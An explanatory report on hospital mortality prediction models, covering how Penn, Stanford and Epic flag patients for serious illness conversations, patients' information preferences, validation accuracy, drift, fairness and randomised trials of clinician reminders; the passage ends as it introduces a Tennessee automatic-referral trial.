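# Mortality prediction models in hospitals and patients who prefer not to know

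## How a predicted death leads to a conversation

A mortality prediction model is software that uses a patient's health record to estimate the chance that the patient will die within a set period, usually between one month and a year. Several American hospitals and cancer clinics run such a model on their patients every day or every week. When a patient's predicted risk passes the hospital's chosen threshold, the patient is flagged on a list or in the record. The flag prompts a doctor, or sometimes another staff member, to talk with the patient about the illness and what the patient would want if it got worse.

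Most seriously ill people want to hear at least something about their prognosis (the expected course of their illness, including how long they are likely to live), but a substantial minority say they do not. The software has already made an estimate by the time anyone asks them. Hospitals are still working out the details of how to use these estimates. The National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, scheduled a webinar series for October, *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care* (2026), partly to explore what health systems should predict and what they should do once they have identified a patient.

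### Why hospitals want a prompt

The usual argument starts with doctors' optimism about survival, but the evidence for that optimism is more mixed outside hospice (comfort-focused care near the end of life). UChicago Medicine's *Doctors overestimate survival times for terminal patients* (2000) reports that doctors who referred dying patients to hospice predicted on average that the patients would live 5.3 times longer than they did. Only 20% of the predictions were accurate. Hospice patients are by definition close to death, so there is more room to overestimate their survival than to underestimate it. Orlovic, Droney and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life*, compared predictions with survival for 98,187 patients in London. Clinicians overestimated survival in 23% of cases and underestimated it in 15%. In *Performance of clinician prediction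 of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, a study of 200 patients, 43.5% of the oncologists' estimates were too short and 23% were too long.

There is stronger evidence that doctors are imprecise over the same range that the models cover. The London clinicians were right 74% of the time when they gave a patient days to live, 32% when they gave weeks or months, and 83% when they gave a year or more. Of the patients they gave months, 37% lived for more than a year and 30% died within two months.

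The other argument is that many patients die with no record of what they wanted. Of 311 patients with blood cancers in *Serious illness conversations and quality of end-of-life care*, 20% had a documented conversation of this kind before death. In *What are you afraid of?*, researchers read the charts of 101 cancer patients on Canadian hospital wards. They found a code status (whether staff should attempt resuscitation) for 85.2%, but a conversation about hopes, concerns or values for only 46.5%. These figures may miss some conversations, since doctors don't always write them down. Timing is also a problem. Half of Canadian patients died within 22 days of being identified as palliative by the health system, according to *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tools for End-of-Life Care Planning Conversations* (Xie and Butcher, 2023), written for Canada's health technology agency.

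In 2017, leaders of Stanford's hospital system noticed that hospital deaths were higher than expected and identified the shortage of recorded conversations as a key cause, according to Stanford Medicine's *Use of Machine Learning, EHR Design and Reporting to Increase Advance Care* (2023). In the cancer clinics where Stanford later introduced its model, 10 of 358 patients had a recorded conversation beforehand.

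A flag also gives staff an excuse to start a conversation, which has little to do with the information it provides. Stephanie Harman, a palliative care physician, said in Stanford Medicine's *Compassionate intelligence*, an article about an early pilot, that the model "gives us an excuse" to bring up planning. Interviews at the same hospital suggested something similar. *Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows* (Li, Smith and colleagues, 2022) reported that nurses and therapists often did not feel able to act when they disagreed with a physician about how sick a patient was. A flag that everyone could see let them start the conversation, whether or not the physician agreed with the prediction.

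### Names for the talk, and for the push

Clinicians use several overlapping terms for these conversations. Advance care planning means recording a patient's wishes in case they may later be unable to speak for themselves. A goals-of-care discussion is a documented conversation about what treatment should aim for and which treatments the patient would refuse. A serious illness conversation is a structured discussion of the patient's understanding, prognosis, goals and fears, often following a written guide. For example, *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) treats serious illness conversations as one type of advance care planning.

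Palliative care is a service rather than a conversation. It helps seriously ill patients with symptoms, distress and planning, whether or not their disease is also being treated, so a patient can have it alongside chemotherapy.

In behavioural economics, a nudge is a prompt that makes an action more likely without requiring it, and a default is what happens if nobody does anything. *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication* (Takvorian, Bekelman and colleagues, 2021) explains why Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's hospital system, turned to nudges. Clinicians tend to believe that their own patient is unlikely to have the bad outcome, so they put the conversation off. Delay then becomes the norm, and the conversation starts to seem appropriate only late in an illness. The paper argues that nudges can redirect such decisions while preserving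 autonomy and choice, but a nudge sent to a doctor preserves the doctor's choice rather than the patient's.

### From the record to the reminder

Suppose a woman with advanced cancer has an appointment on a Tuesday at one of the nine Penn clinics where Manz and colleagues ran their trial in 2019. On the Thursday morning before, the model calculates her risk of dying within 180 days from the structured data in her record (coded entries rather than doctors' free text). It does the same for every patient with an appointment in the coming week.

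The model's predictions depend on the quality of the entries in a patient's record. In the early Stanford pilot, the model listed one patient as near death because a doctor had ordered a scan under a brain tumour code. The doctor later wrote in the record that there was no brain tumour.

Suppose the woman's predicted risk is 30%. She is flagged only if her risk is at least 10% and she is among the six highest-risk patients on her clinician's schedule for the week. The same score could therefore get her flagged one week and not another, depending on who else her oncologist is seeing. A risk of 30% would not be unusual among flagged patients. The median predicted risk among high-risk patients was about 35%, so most of them were predicted to be more likely than not to be alive six months later.

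The oncologist gets an email with a link to the list, whose heading describes these as patients "who may benefit from an SIC" (serious illness conversation). The heading presents a prediction about death as advice to have a conversation. The email also includes a count of the oncologist's own recent conversations and a comparison with colleagues. On Tuesday morning, a text message reminds the oncologist to consider having the conversation. The text is sent by default, unless the oncologist has ticked a box to stop it or someone has recorded a conversation with the patient in the past two months.

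The oncologist then decides whether to act on the flag. A decision not to act is called an override. Ignoring the text is common, and nothing happens to clinicians who do. Penn kept the reminders as routine care after the trial, but in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, a later trial there, Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) found that more than 80% of high-risk patients still had no documented conversation.

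If the talk takes place, the oncologist writes it up in the planning section of the record. The hospital infers how many serious illness conversations took place by counting only the notes that use the preformatted template.

Li and colleagues built a similar system for Stanford's general medicine wards, where a model scored every admitted patient every 24 hours. Staff saw a yes-or-no mark instead of a percentage, partly because the model had not been optimised for calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed death rates. Clicking the mark opened a shared form. An occupational therapist could start the conversation and fill in part of the form, but only physicians discussed prognosis. The model flagged 22% of hospital stays, and the team aimed for a completed conversation in 10% of those.

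| Setting | Prediction | Who receives a flag | What staff see | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn cancer clinics | Death within 180 days | Up to six patients per clinician per week, each at 10% risk or more | A list of names, then a text message | Manz and colleagues |
| Stanford cancer clinics | Median survival time | Patients with metastatic cancer, a predicted survival of two years or less and no recent record of a talk about prognosis | A weekly email with survival in bands, starting at 0–6 months | Stanford Medicine |
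| Stanford medical wards | Death within 12 months | Patients above a cut-off set at the top quarter of predicted risk | A mark in the patient list | Li and colleagues |

Thresholds for flagging a patient differ widely. Harman's list in the early pilot held patients with a predicted risk of 90% or more of dying in three to twelve months, while at Penn a 10% risk of dying within six months could be enough. A flag therefore means very little unless one knows which software produced it and what threshold the hospital chose.

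### The conversation guide

Penn and Stanford both train their staff to hold the conversation using a guide from Ariadne Labs, a health research centre run by a Boston hospital and Harvard's school of public health. The wording below is from Ariadne Labs' *Serious Illness Conversation Guide* (2023).

The clinician first proposes to talk about the patient's health and what matters to the patient, and asks whether this would be okay. Next, the clinician asks what the patient understands about their health now. The clinician then asks how much information about what might be ahead would be helpful to discuss today. This last question is about the patient's information preference, which is what, and how much, the patient says they want to hear.

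Before giving any prognosis, the clinician asks permission again: "Can I share my understanding of what may be ahead with your health?" If the patient agrees, the clinician does one of three things: says that prediction is difficult and warns that the patient could get sick quickly, gives a range of time such as weeks to months, or warns that it may get harder to do things. Only the range of time indicates how long the patient may live, and none of the three options includes a figure like "30% within 180 days", so a clinician who has seen such a figure must translate it or leave it out.

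The clinician then allows a silence before asking about the patient's most important goals if their health got worse, their biggest worries, what gives them strength and which activities bring them joy. The clinician also asks how much the patient would go through for the possibility of more time, how much the people closest to them know about their wishes, and what they hope for. Finally, the clinician sums up, recommends a plan, asks how it seems to the patient and promises support. The clinician writes the note afterward.

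Some changes to the wording of Ariadne Labs' *Serious Illness Conversation Guide* affect consent. The 2016 version includes the instruction to clinicians "Tailor information to patient preference". The opening line of the 2017 version named the subject as "what is ahead with your illness". The 2023 opening is gentler, but a patient who says yes to it has agreed to something vaguer. According to *Redesigning a Serious Illness Conversation Guide* (2026), the revision drew on 59 clinicians and experts and 11 patients and caregivers. One theme was that the introduction should ensure the patient has "a voice and choice".

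Local versions of the guide can drop some of the requests for permission. Stanford Medicine's *Serious Illness Conversation Guide* (2024) keeps the opening request and the question about information, but replaces the second request for permission with a statement: "I want to share my understanding of where things are with your health". A patient who wants to hear little can still say so when asked the question about information, but it is then up to the clinician to remember the answer.

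### What a patient can accept or decline

None of these versions has a line about software. The guide dates from before the prompts, and its questions cover only part of what now happens to a flagged patient. There are four separate things that such a patient might accept or decline:

- being scored at all
- learning that software flagged them
- hearing the estimate, whether as a percentage or as a range of time
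- talking about their wishes without hearing an estimate

Scoring is automatic at Penn and on Stanford's wards, and patients have no say in it. The review board for the Penn trial waived informed consent on the grounds that the trial evaluated a health system initiative and posed minimal risk, so patients could be scored without being told. The model also scored patients in clinics that had not yet started the reminders, but the researchers kept those lists from the clinicians.

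On whether patients learn about the flag, the later Penn trial is unusual because the hospital wrote to them. Takvorian and colleagues designed the message to present serious illness conversations as a routine part of cancer care, and it included three questions to answer before the visit. But the trial enrolled only patients with a predicted risk of at least 10%, so people received a message about routine care because of a model's prediction. They could unsubscribe from the messages, and 2.5% did, but this did not opt them out of the score.

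The guide works best on the question of whether a patient wants to hear the estimate, because the clinician asks about that directly. Patients can also have the conversation without an estimate. In two of Stanford's cancer clinics, lay care coaches phone patients and go through every part of the guide except prognosis. But Stanford expects the doctor to discuss prognosis afterward, so the coach's call is more a step toward the estimate than an alternative to it.

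The four can also conflict. If a doctor tells a patient that software flagged her as likely to die within the year, she has heard an estimate, whether she wanted one or not. Even an offer to tell her reveals something, because she can guess that patients with good scores don't get the offer. A clinic could avoid this by asking every patient at the first visit, before any score exists, whether they want an estimate.

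## Validation studies: how accurate the predictions are

A validation study compares a model's predictions with what later happened to the patients. Li and colleagues did this for the model on Stanford's medical wards, using the records of 5,965 patients. Of the patients the model flagged, 60% died within 12 months. Many of the other 40% were probably ill enough for a talk about their wishes to make sense, but a doctor who told every flagged patient to expect death within the year would have misled them.

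### How researchers train a model

Researchers train a model on old records of patients already known to have died during the prediction period or survived it. For Penn's cancer model, Parikh, Manz and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*, used the records of 26,525 people who had visited the hospital system's cancer clinics in the first half of 2016. They randomly picked one visit per patient and took 559 inputs from the record up to that day: age, sex, counts of diagnosis codes, and summaries of common laboratory tests from the previous 180 days. The outcome was death within 180 days of the visit, which occurred in 4% of patients. The training software searched for the combination of inputs that best separated the patients who died from those who survived. One of the most useful inputs was albumin, a blood protein that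 was lower on average in the patients who died.

An input can help predict death without causing it or having an obvious connection to it. The cancer model that Stanford trained in 2020 has 4,279 inputs, including phrases from doctors' notes. The phrase that most often lowered a patient's predicted survival was "total by". Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025), in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, traced it to notes that track the size of tumours. Doctors write those notes mainly for patients in clinical trials, who have often run out of standard treatments.

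A flexible model can fit the quirks of its training records, so researchers have to test it on patients left out of its training. Parikh and colleagues set aside a random 30% of their patients. This is a fairly easy test because those patients attended the same clinics in the same months as the training patients. Predicting outcomes for later patients is a harder test, and predicting them for patients at another hospital is usually harder still.

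Most research in the area has gone no further than internal testing. Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, reviewed 121 studies, of which 51 predicted death or survival. Of all 121, 80 had only tested a model internally, 20 had tested one on outside data or at several sites, and 21 had put one into clinical use.

### What counts as accurate

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients, and 100 of them die within the year. The counts in this table are invented.

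| Average predicted risk | Patients | Deaths predicted | Deaths observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 30 |
| 4% | 700 | 28 | 30 |

If the hospital flags only the patients in the top row, 40 of the 100 flagged patients die within the period, so the positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who die) is 40%. There are 100 deaths in total, so the sensitivity (the share of deaths that were flagged) is also 40%.

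Calibration, or how well the predicted risks match the death rates, is good in the bottom row, where the model predicts 28 deaths and 30 occur. It is poor in the top row, where the predicted risk averages 50% but only 40% of patients die.

Discrimination is the model's ability to rank patients who die above patients who survive. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. A model that guessed at random would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. In the table, the AUC is 0.75 if patients in the same row count as tied and a tie counts as half.

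If the hospital halved every predicted risk, the AUC would stay at 0.75 and the same 100 patients would top the list, but the percentages would be badly wrong. A model can therefore be good enough for deciding whom to talk to first but too inaccurate for telling a patient their chances.

### The Penn models since 2019

Parikh and colleagues compared three types of model and got AUCs of 0.86 to 0.88 on patients they had set aside for testing. A conventional regression with 34 variables did about as well as two machine learning methods that used many more. One of those methods had an AUC of 0.98 on its training records and 0.88 on the test patients, so testing it on the training records would have greatly overstated its accuracy.

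The researchers then flagged the 2% of patients with the highest predicted risk of dying within 180 days. With the best of the three models, 51% of the flagged patients died in that time, compared with 3.4% of the rest. After 500 days, 64% of the flagged patients had died. Because the researchers flagged so few people, they caught only about a quarter of the deaths.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, since Penn went on to run a model every week on current patients. *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization*, a later Penn study of visits from 2018 to 2020, reports an overall AUC of 0.89 for the weekly model, in line with the earlier tests. Calibration was less reliable. According to Physician's Weekly, a test on current patients found that the algorithm overestimated the risk of death for patients with a risk above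 10%.

The error affects the patients Penn flags, because 10% is also the lowest risk at which it flags anyone. A flagged patient with a predicted risk of 30% probably had a somewhat better than 70% chance of surviving six months. Some of the overestimate may come from incomplete records, though. Gensheimer and colleagues point out that hospital and government files miss some deaths, which makes a well-calibrated model appear to overestimate risk.

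### Independent tests of Epic's index

A hospital that can't build its own model can use one from its record software supplier. Epic Systems, which has about 41% of the inpatient market, offers its customers an End of Life Care Index. The index is a regression on age, laboratory results, diagnoses, medications and similar entries. It scores every adult patient from 0 to 100 on their risk of dying within a year.

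Epic's own tests at three sites gave a combined AUC of 0.89. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) found three independent tests, with 217,885 patients in total and a combined AUC of 0.76. The AUC varied a lot, from 0.82 among older adults in the southeastern United States to 0.73 among Stanford outpatients with metastatic cancer and 0.71 among 871 cancer inpatients at Northwestern University. The Northwestern result isn't quite comparable, because the researchers tested the index against death within six months, as Liu explains in *EMR tools only moderately accurate at predicting 6 month mortality*.

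Some of the drop is expected, because it's much harder to rank two people who both have metastatic cancer than to rank a healthy 30-year-old below a frail 90-year-old. Epic also warns customers that the index may work less well for cancer patients because it leaves out cancer stage. Even so, Epic reported an AUC of 0.86 for cancer patients, well above what Gensheimer and colleagues found at Stanford.

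Researchers compared Epic's index with Stanford's cancer model on the same 1,283 patients, 297 of whom died within a year. Epic's high-risk threshold flagged 484 patients, and 186 of them died, a positive predictive value of 38%. The Stanford model had an AUC of 0.82. When the researchers set it to flag 484 patients as well, they reported a positive predictive value of 65%, which can't be right because 65% of 484 is about 315, more than the 297 patients who died. The sensitivity they reported, 75%, implies that about 223 of the flagged patients died, a positive predictive value of 46%.

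Stanford's model still does better, correctly predicting about 37 more deaths with the same number of flags. It had an advantage because Stanford trained it on its own patients with metastatic cancer. Gensheimer and colleagues say it would not work well at another hospital.

Epic also tells customers that the score, which runs from 0 to 100, is not a calibrated risk. In Epic's own data, only 25% of patients who scored 45 or more died within a year. A doctor who read a score of 60 as a 60% chance of death would usually be far too pessimistic.

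### Choosing a threshold

The large study of older adults shows the trade-off a hospital makes when it moves the threshold. IMPACT Collaboratory's *Career Development Awardee Frechman explores Epic End of Life Care Index* (2025) describes the patients as people in a single health system who were aged 65 or over and lived in the community. About 270 of every 10,000 died within a year.

With a threshold of 15, Epic's index would flag about 1,300 of those 10,000 people, including about 154 who die within a year. With a threshold of 45, it would flag about 280 people, including about 62 who die within a year. The lower threshold would therefore identify about 92 more of the people who die, but it would also flag about 900 more people who will still be alive a year later.

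Stanford's ward model also misses many deaths. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports that, of the 5,965 patients, 24% died and the model flagged 23%. Combined with the positive predictive value, these figures imply that the model did not flag about 42% of the patients who died.

| Model and threshold | Patients | Died within the period | Flagged | Positive predictive value | Deaths caught | Source |
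|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn, top 2% of risk | Cancer outpatients | 4% in 180 days | 2% | 51% | About 25% | Parikh and colleagues |
| Stanford ward model | Hospital inpatients | 24% in a year | 23% | About 60% | About 58% | Lu and colleagues |
| Stanford cancer model | Metastatic cancer | 23% in a year | 38% | About 46% | 75% | Gensheimer and colleagues |
| Epic, 45 | Metastatic cancer | 23% in a year | 38% | 38% | 63% | Gensheimer and colleagues |
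| Epic, 45 | Aged 65 or over | 2.7% in a year | About 3% | 22% | 23% | Patel and colleagues |
| Epic, 15 | Aged 65 or over | 2.7% in a year | About 13% | 12% | 57% | Patel and colleagues |

Positive predictive value is a poor way to rank these models because it depends heavily on the death rate among the patients studied. Selecting at random from the metastatic cancer patients would give a positive predictive value of 23%, so Epic's 38% is a modest gain. Selecting at random from the older adults would give 2.7%, so 22% is about eight times better than chance, even though most of the flagged people survive.

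No threshold is right for every hospital. A hospital that worries mainly about patients dying without a recorded conversation has reason to set it low. But a low threshold also leads to conversations with more patients who aren't close to death and would rather not hear a prognosis.

### Accuracy over time

Models can get worse after a hospital starts using them, which researchers call drift. The largest study here concerns a related score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for about five million people to predict hospitalisation or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) found that the positive predictive value for the tenth of veterans with the highest scores fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. They found no significant drift before the pandemic.

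Much of this fall occurred because hospitalisation or death became less common among all the veterans, going from 3.8% to 3.0%. In both years, the flagged veterans had just under five times the average rate, and the AUC held steady, so the score still identified higher-risk veterans about as well as before. But the predicted risks no longer matched the outcomes well for the veterans with the highest scores, and a larger share of flags were false alarms. Among flagged veterans who had a palliative care visit, the share who were neither hospitalised nor dead within 90 days rose from 61% to 69% between the 2018 and 2020 scores.

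*Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022) describes a large and lasting fall in the number of high-risk patients that Penn's cancer model identified during the pandemic. This may be partly because patients were having fewer laboratory tests. In the 2019 version, the researchers replaced a missing test result with the median for all patients, so a very sick person who skipped a blood test could appear less sick. Overall calibration and discrimination did not decline markedly, so a hospital that monitored only those measures could have missed the change.

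Models don't always drift. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* tested a lung cancer model on later patients and found an AUC of 0.84 and calibration that held without adjustment. The model used only information available at diagnosis, which may have protected it from changes in how often patients saw a doctor or had a test.

### Accuracy in different groups

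A model can perform well overall but badly for some patients. Few researchers check for this. Of the 121 studies that Zaidi and colleagues reviewed, 105 did not address equity.

Studies that check whether these models work equally well across patient groups disagree. In *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, Ganta, Kia and colleagues (2024) tested a model of death within 180 days on 43,274 patients at Mount Sinai in New York. The AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.77 across racial groups. They also compared how often the model flagged patients in each group and how often it caught deaths, and concluded that it had no racial bias. *Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk* (2023) covered three urban hospitals and tested a model meant to trigger palliative care consultations. Accuracy, false alarms and missed deaths all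 differed by race, ethnicity, age, insurance and socioeconomic status, according to Health Insurance Week's *Researchers from University of Pennsylvania Report Recent Findings in Electronic Medical Records* (2024).

Accuracy also varied with age at Stanford. For metastatic cancer patients aged 60 or under, Epic's index had an AUC of 0.81, but for those aged 73 or over it was 0.70. The gap was much smaller for Stanford's own model, at 0.85 and 0.82. The results for Black patients are nearly useless because there were only 32 of them. For Epic's index, the plausible range of AUCs in that group ran from 0.57, close to guessing, to 0.94.

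Lu and colleagues tested Epic's index and Stanford's ward model and found that both missed more of the high-risk Hispanic or Latino men whose race was recorded as "Other". The researchers asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died, rather than waiting a year to see which patients did. Their audit therefore measures agreement with doctors, so a model that underestimates the risk for some group will look accurate if doctors underestimate it too.

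Some patients have no score to check. In *Equity in using artificial intelligence mortality predictions to target goals of care*, Piscitello, Schell and colleagues found that severely ill patients without a score were more likely to be non-White and to have Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. If staff offer goals-of-care discussions only to patients with high scores, they may miss severely ill patients who have no score.

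### Predictions that help bring about a death

A validation study counts a predicted death as correct whatever led to it. Suppose a doctor expects a patient to die soon, and they agree that the patient won't go to intensive care. The patient then gets pneumonia and dies on the ward. Intensive care might have given the patient another year, but the record shows only that a patient with such an agreement died. A model trained on many records like this will predict a higher risk of death for patients who have made the same choice.

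Some models do use these decisions as inputs. *Advancing screening tool for hospice needs and end-of-life decision-making process* describes a score for emergency patients in Taipei that includes whether the patient already has a do-not-resuscitate order. After the researchers adjusted for age, cancer and how ill the patients were on arrival, those with an order had about twice the odds of dying within a year as those without one.

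Stanford's cancer model also counts a code for advance care planning against the patient. The code was among the five strongest reasons for a shorter predicted survival in 406 of the 1,399 patients that Gensheimer and colleagues studied. So the conversation that a flag is supposed to start can shorten the patient's next predicted survival. Stanford's rule against flagging patients with a recently recorded talk about prognosis should at least prevent a run of flags.

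The numbers from Taipei and Stanford could arise because the decisions hasten death, or because a do-not-resuscitate order is a sign of illness that the other inputs don't capture. The second explanation is plausible because doctors mostly discuss resuscitation with people who are already very ill.

The study dates give some indication of whether the predictions could have influenced the deaths. Parikh and colleagues used clinic visits from 2016, before Penn began sending reminders, so the flags can't have influenced those deaths, although doctors' own expectations could have. The Stanford cancer patients had their visits in 2021 and 2022, when Stanford was already using the predictions to encourage advance care planning. If some flagged patients then chose less treatment and died sooner, the model would look more accurate than it was. A flag that led to better care might also keep a patient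 alive and then count as a false alarm. To distinguish these effects, researchers would need to compare deaths among similar patients whose doctors did and did not see the predictions.

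## Randomised trials: reminders to doctors and automatic referrals

A randomised trial randomly assigns which doctors see the predictions, so researchers can separate the effect of a flag from the effect of the illness that led to it. Manz and colleagues ran such a trial at Penn in 2019, introducing the reminders to the clinics in random order.

The reminders raised the rate of recorded conversations from very low to fairly low. Automatic referral to palliative care had a larger effect. None of the trial reports gives distress results separately for patients who wanted no prognosis, and only one describes asking patients how much they wanted to know.

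### Starting the clinics in random order

The Penn trial had a stepped-wedge cluster design. In a cluster trial, researchers randomise whole groups, such as clinics, instead of individual patients. This made sense at Penn because an oncologist who got reminders about some patients might think differently about the rest. In a stepped-wedge trial, every group starts without the intervention and switches to it at a randomly assigned time.

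The researchers combined the two smallest of the nine clinics, which left eight groups.

| Weeks | Groups with reminders | Groups without |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0 | 8 |
| 5–8 | 2 | 6 |
| 9–12 | 4 | 4 |
| 13–16 | 6 | 2 |
| 17 onward | 8 | 0 |

The design suits a hospital that plans to introduce the reminders everywhere anyway. Its main weakness is that visits with reminders took place later in the year, on average, than visits without them, so anything else that changed in those months could look like an effect of the reminders. The mix of patients also changed. Gastrointestinal cancers made up 5% of visits without reminders and 20% of visits with them, while myeloma, a blood cancer, went from 21% to 5%. The researchers adjusted for clinic and time period, and some of their results depend heavily on that adjustment.

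All 78 clinicians had trained with the conversation guide at least three months earlier, and for about a year they had received weekly emails comparing their number of conversations with their colleagues'. The intervention added the lists and the texts and revised the email. Because each clinic got all of this at once, nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the predictions. Texts about patients picked by a nurse might have worked just as well. Manz and colleagues think sending the texts by default may have mattered most.

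### More conversations at Penn

In the first analysis, of 14,607 patients, clinicians recorded a serious illness conversation after 3.6% of visits with high-risk patients when there were no reminders, and after 15.2% when there were. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the clinics for 40 weeks and included 20,506 patients. The rate rose from 3.4% to 13.5%, so most of the early gain lasted.

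That fourfold rise doesn't account for differences between clinics or changes over time. After adjustment for both, the odds of a conversation (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 2.6 times as high with the reminders, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 3.7. The raw figures would give about 4.5. The adjusted effect is still large, but every clinic had the reminders from week 17, so there was no comparison group for the last 24 weeks.

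The system led to more conversations with patients whom the model had not put at high risk. These patients accounted for about 60% of the conversations in the reminder period, and their rate rose from 0.9% to 3.0% of visits. Manz and colleagues suggest that oncologists got into the habit of thinking about mortality. The weekly email may also have contributed, since oncologists could raise the number of conversations it reported by talking with any patient.

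Even so, most of the patients who died had no recorded conversation, although the share who had one rose from 19.5% to 31.4%. Manz and colleagues give several possible reasons for the low rates among high-risk patients, including lack of time, short follow-up, conversations that clinicians didn't record in the right place, and patients whom the model had wrongly put at high risk. They don't mention patients declining. The trial counted only completed templates, so a patient who declined would usually have looked the same as one whose oncologist never offered the conversation.

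### Treatment near death

The researchers also compared the care of 1,188 patients who died, and the hospice figures cover 856 of them. Systemic therapy here means chemotherapy or a checkpoint inhibitor, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer.

| Outcome | All, before reminders | All, with reminders | High-risk, before | High-risk, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic therapy in last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 7.2% |
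| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| Intensive care in last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% | 15.5% | 17.2% |
| Enrolment in hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% | 63.7% | 64.8% |
| Average days in hospice | 23.9 | 25.5 | 26.3 | 25.0 |

Only the fall in late systemic therapy among all patients was statistically significant. It is weaker evidence than it looks. Among the high-risk patients, the people the texts were about, the rate fell by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Most of the overall fall came from the other patients. Subtracting the high-risk patients from the totals leaves 9 of 50 before the reminders and 22 of 261 with them, or 18% and 8%. (The published table has 12.9% and 6.3% for this group, but its denominators there don't match the rest of the table.)

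Much of the reported reduction also depends on the adjustment. The raw odds of late therapy were about 30% lower with the reminders, while the adjusted odds were 75% lower. The adjusted reduction for all patients is larger than the reductions for high-risk patients and for everyone else, though it would normally fall between them. Only 24 patients in the comparison group had late therapy, so a few different decisions could have changed the result. The reminders may well have reduced late therapy somewhat, but a 75% reduction isn't believable on this evidence.

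Manz and colleagues stated in their first report that there were no adverse events, but they did not measure mood, distress or quality of life, or ask patients how the conversations had affected them.

### The quality of the conversations

Reminders that lead to more conversations could also make them worse if oncologists rush through them to clear a list. Li, Ferrell and colleagues tested this in *Impact of behavioral nudges on the quality of serious illness conversations*, using 318 conversations from the Penn trial, half with reminders and half without, matched by clinician. They scored each write-up out of 10 for the number of topics it covered and counted 8 or more as high quality.

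The odds of a high-quality conversation were almost identical in the two groups. Clinicians who received reminders were more likely to write about their relationship with the patient, but their odds of writing about the family's involvement were 44% lower.

This is reassuring about the notes, but nobody audio-recorded the conversations, according to *Time of Clinic Appointment and Serious Illness Communication in Oncology*, a later analysis of the same trial. A clinician can write a thorough note after a clumsy conversation, or cover every topic with a patient who would have preferred to skip one. Covering more topics raises the score, so a clinician who left out the prognosis at the patient's request could score lower.

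### Messages to patients as well as doctors

With the texts now routine at Penn, Takvorian and colleagues tested whether two additions would help. From September 2021 to March 2022, they enrolled 4,450 high-risk patients, whose clinicians could all get the texts. They randomised whether teams of clinicians received weekly comparisons with their peers and, separately, whether patients received a short questionnaire before their visit.

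The ASCO Post's *Two-Pronged Nudges Result in Timely Conversations Around Priorities of Cancer Care* describes a 2026 trial of a similar combination with 1,051 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. In one group, clinicians got an email before the visit. In a second, patients got a letter and questionnaire by post. A third group had both, and a fourth had neither. The researchers also used language-processing software to search doctors' ordinary notes for records of conversations.

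| Patients with a recorded conversation | Neither addition | Clinician only | Patient only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn, within six months | 11.2% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 14.1% |
| Dana-Farber, within 60 days | 10.7% | 16.7% | 10.6% | 17.3% |
| Dana-Farber, including ordinary notes | 22.6% | 28.8% | 22.3% | 32.5% |

Messages to patients had no effect on their own in either trial. At Penn, the two additions together had a small, barely statistically significant effect. Referrals to palliative care stayed at about 8% in all four groups, and aggressive care near death did not differ reliably.

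The Dana-Farber researchers selected patients who were starting a treatment associated with a poor prognosis, rather than using a mortality prediction model. The trial didn't compare the two methods, but it suggests that a clinic can find suitable patients without a model. Cody Cotner, one of the trial's leaders, said of such reminders that "when they feel like noise, they get ignored". ecancer's *Well-timed nudges help care providers to honor the wishes of patients* (2026) reports that the researchers limited them to three visits per patient.

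Including ordinary notes (the last row of the table) roughly doubled the number of conversations found at Dana-Farber, so Penn's count of templates probably missed many. Including these notes also widened the gap between the group with both messages and the group with neither, so the messages seem to have led to more conversations rather than just persuading doctors to record them in the right place.

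Only Takvorian and colleagues report asking patients how much they wanted to know. Of the 2,267 patients assigned the questionnaire, 1,166 answered it, and 1,030 of those wanted "all the details" from their care team. The other 136, about 12%, didn't choose that answer. The true share could be higher, because someone who avoids thinking about a prognosis may also avoid a questionnaire about it. "All the details" is also broad, and a patient who chose it might want every detail of the treatment but no estimate of survival.

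The published results don't include separate outcomes for those 136 people, so it isn't clear whether their oncologists had the conversation anyway, whether it included a prognosis, or how the patients felt afterward. Eight patients reported concerns about the messages.

### Automatic referral in Tennessee

In the BE-a-PAL trial, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a palliative care visit if the oncologist did nothing, whereas at Penn the patient had no conversation unless the oncologist acted. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which took place at 15 clinics of Tennessee Oncology, a network that treats an estimated 37% of the state's cancer patients. It included 562 patients with stage III or IV lung cancer or gastrointestinal cancers other than colorectal cancer.

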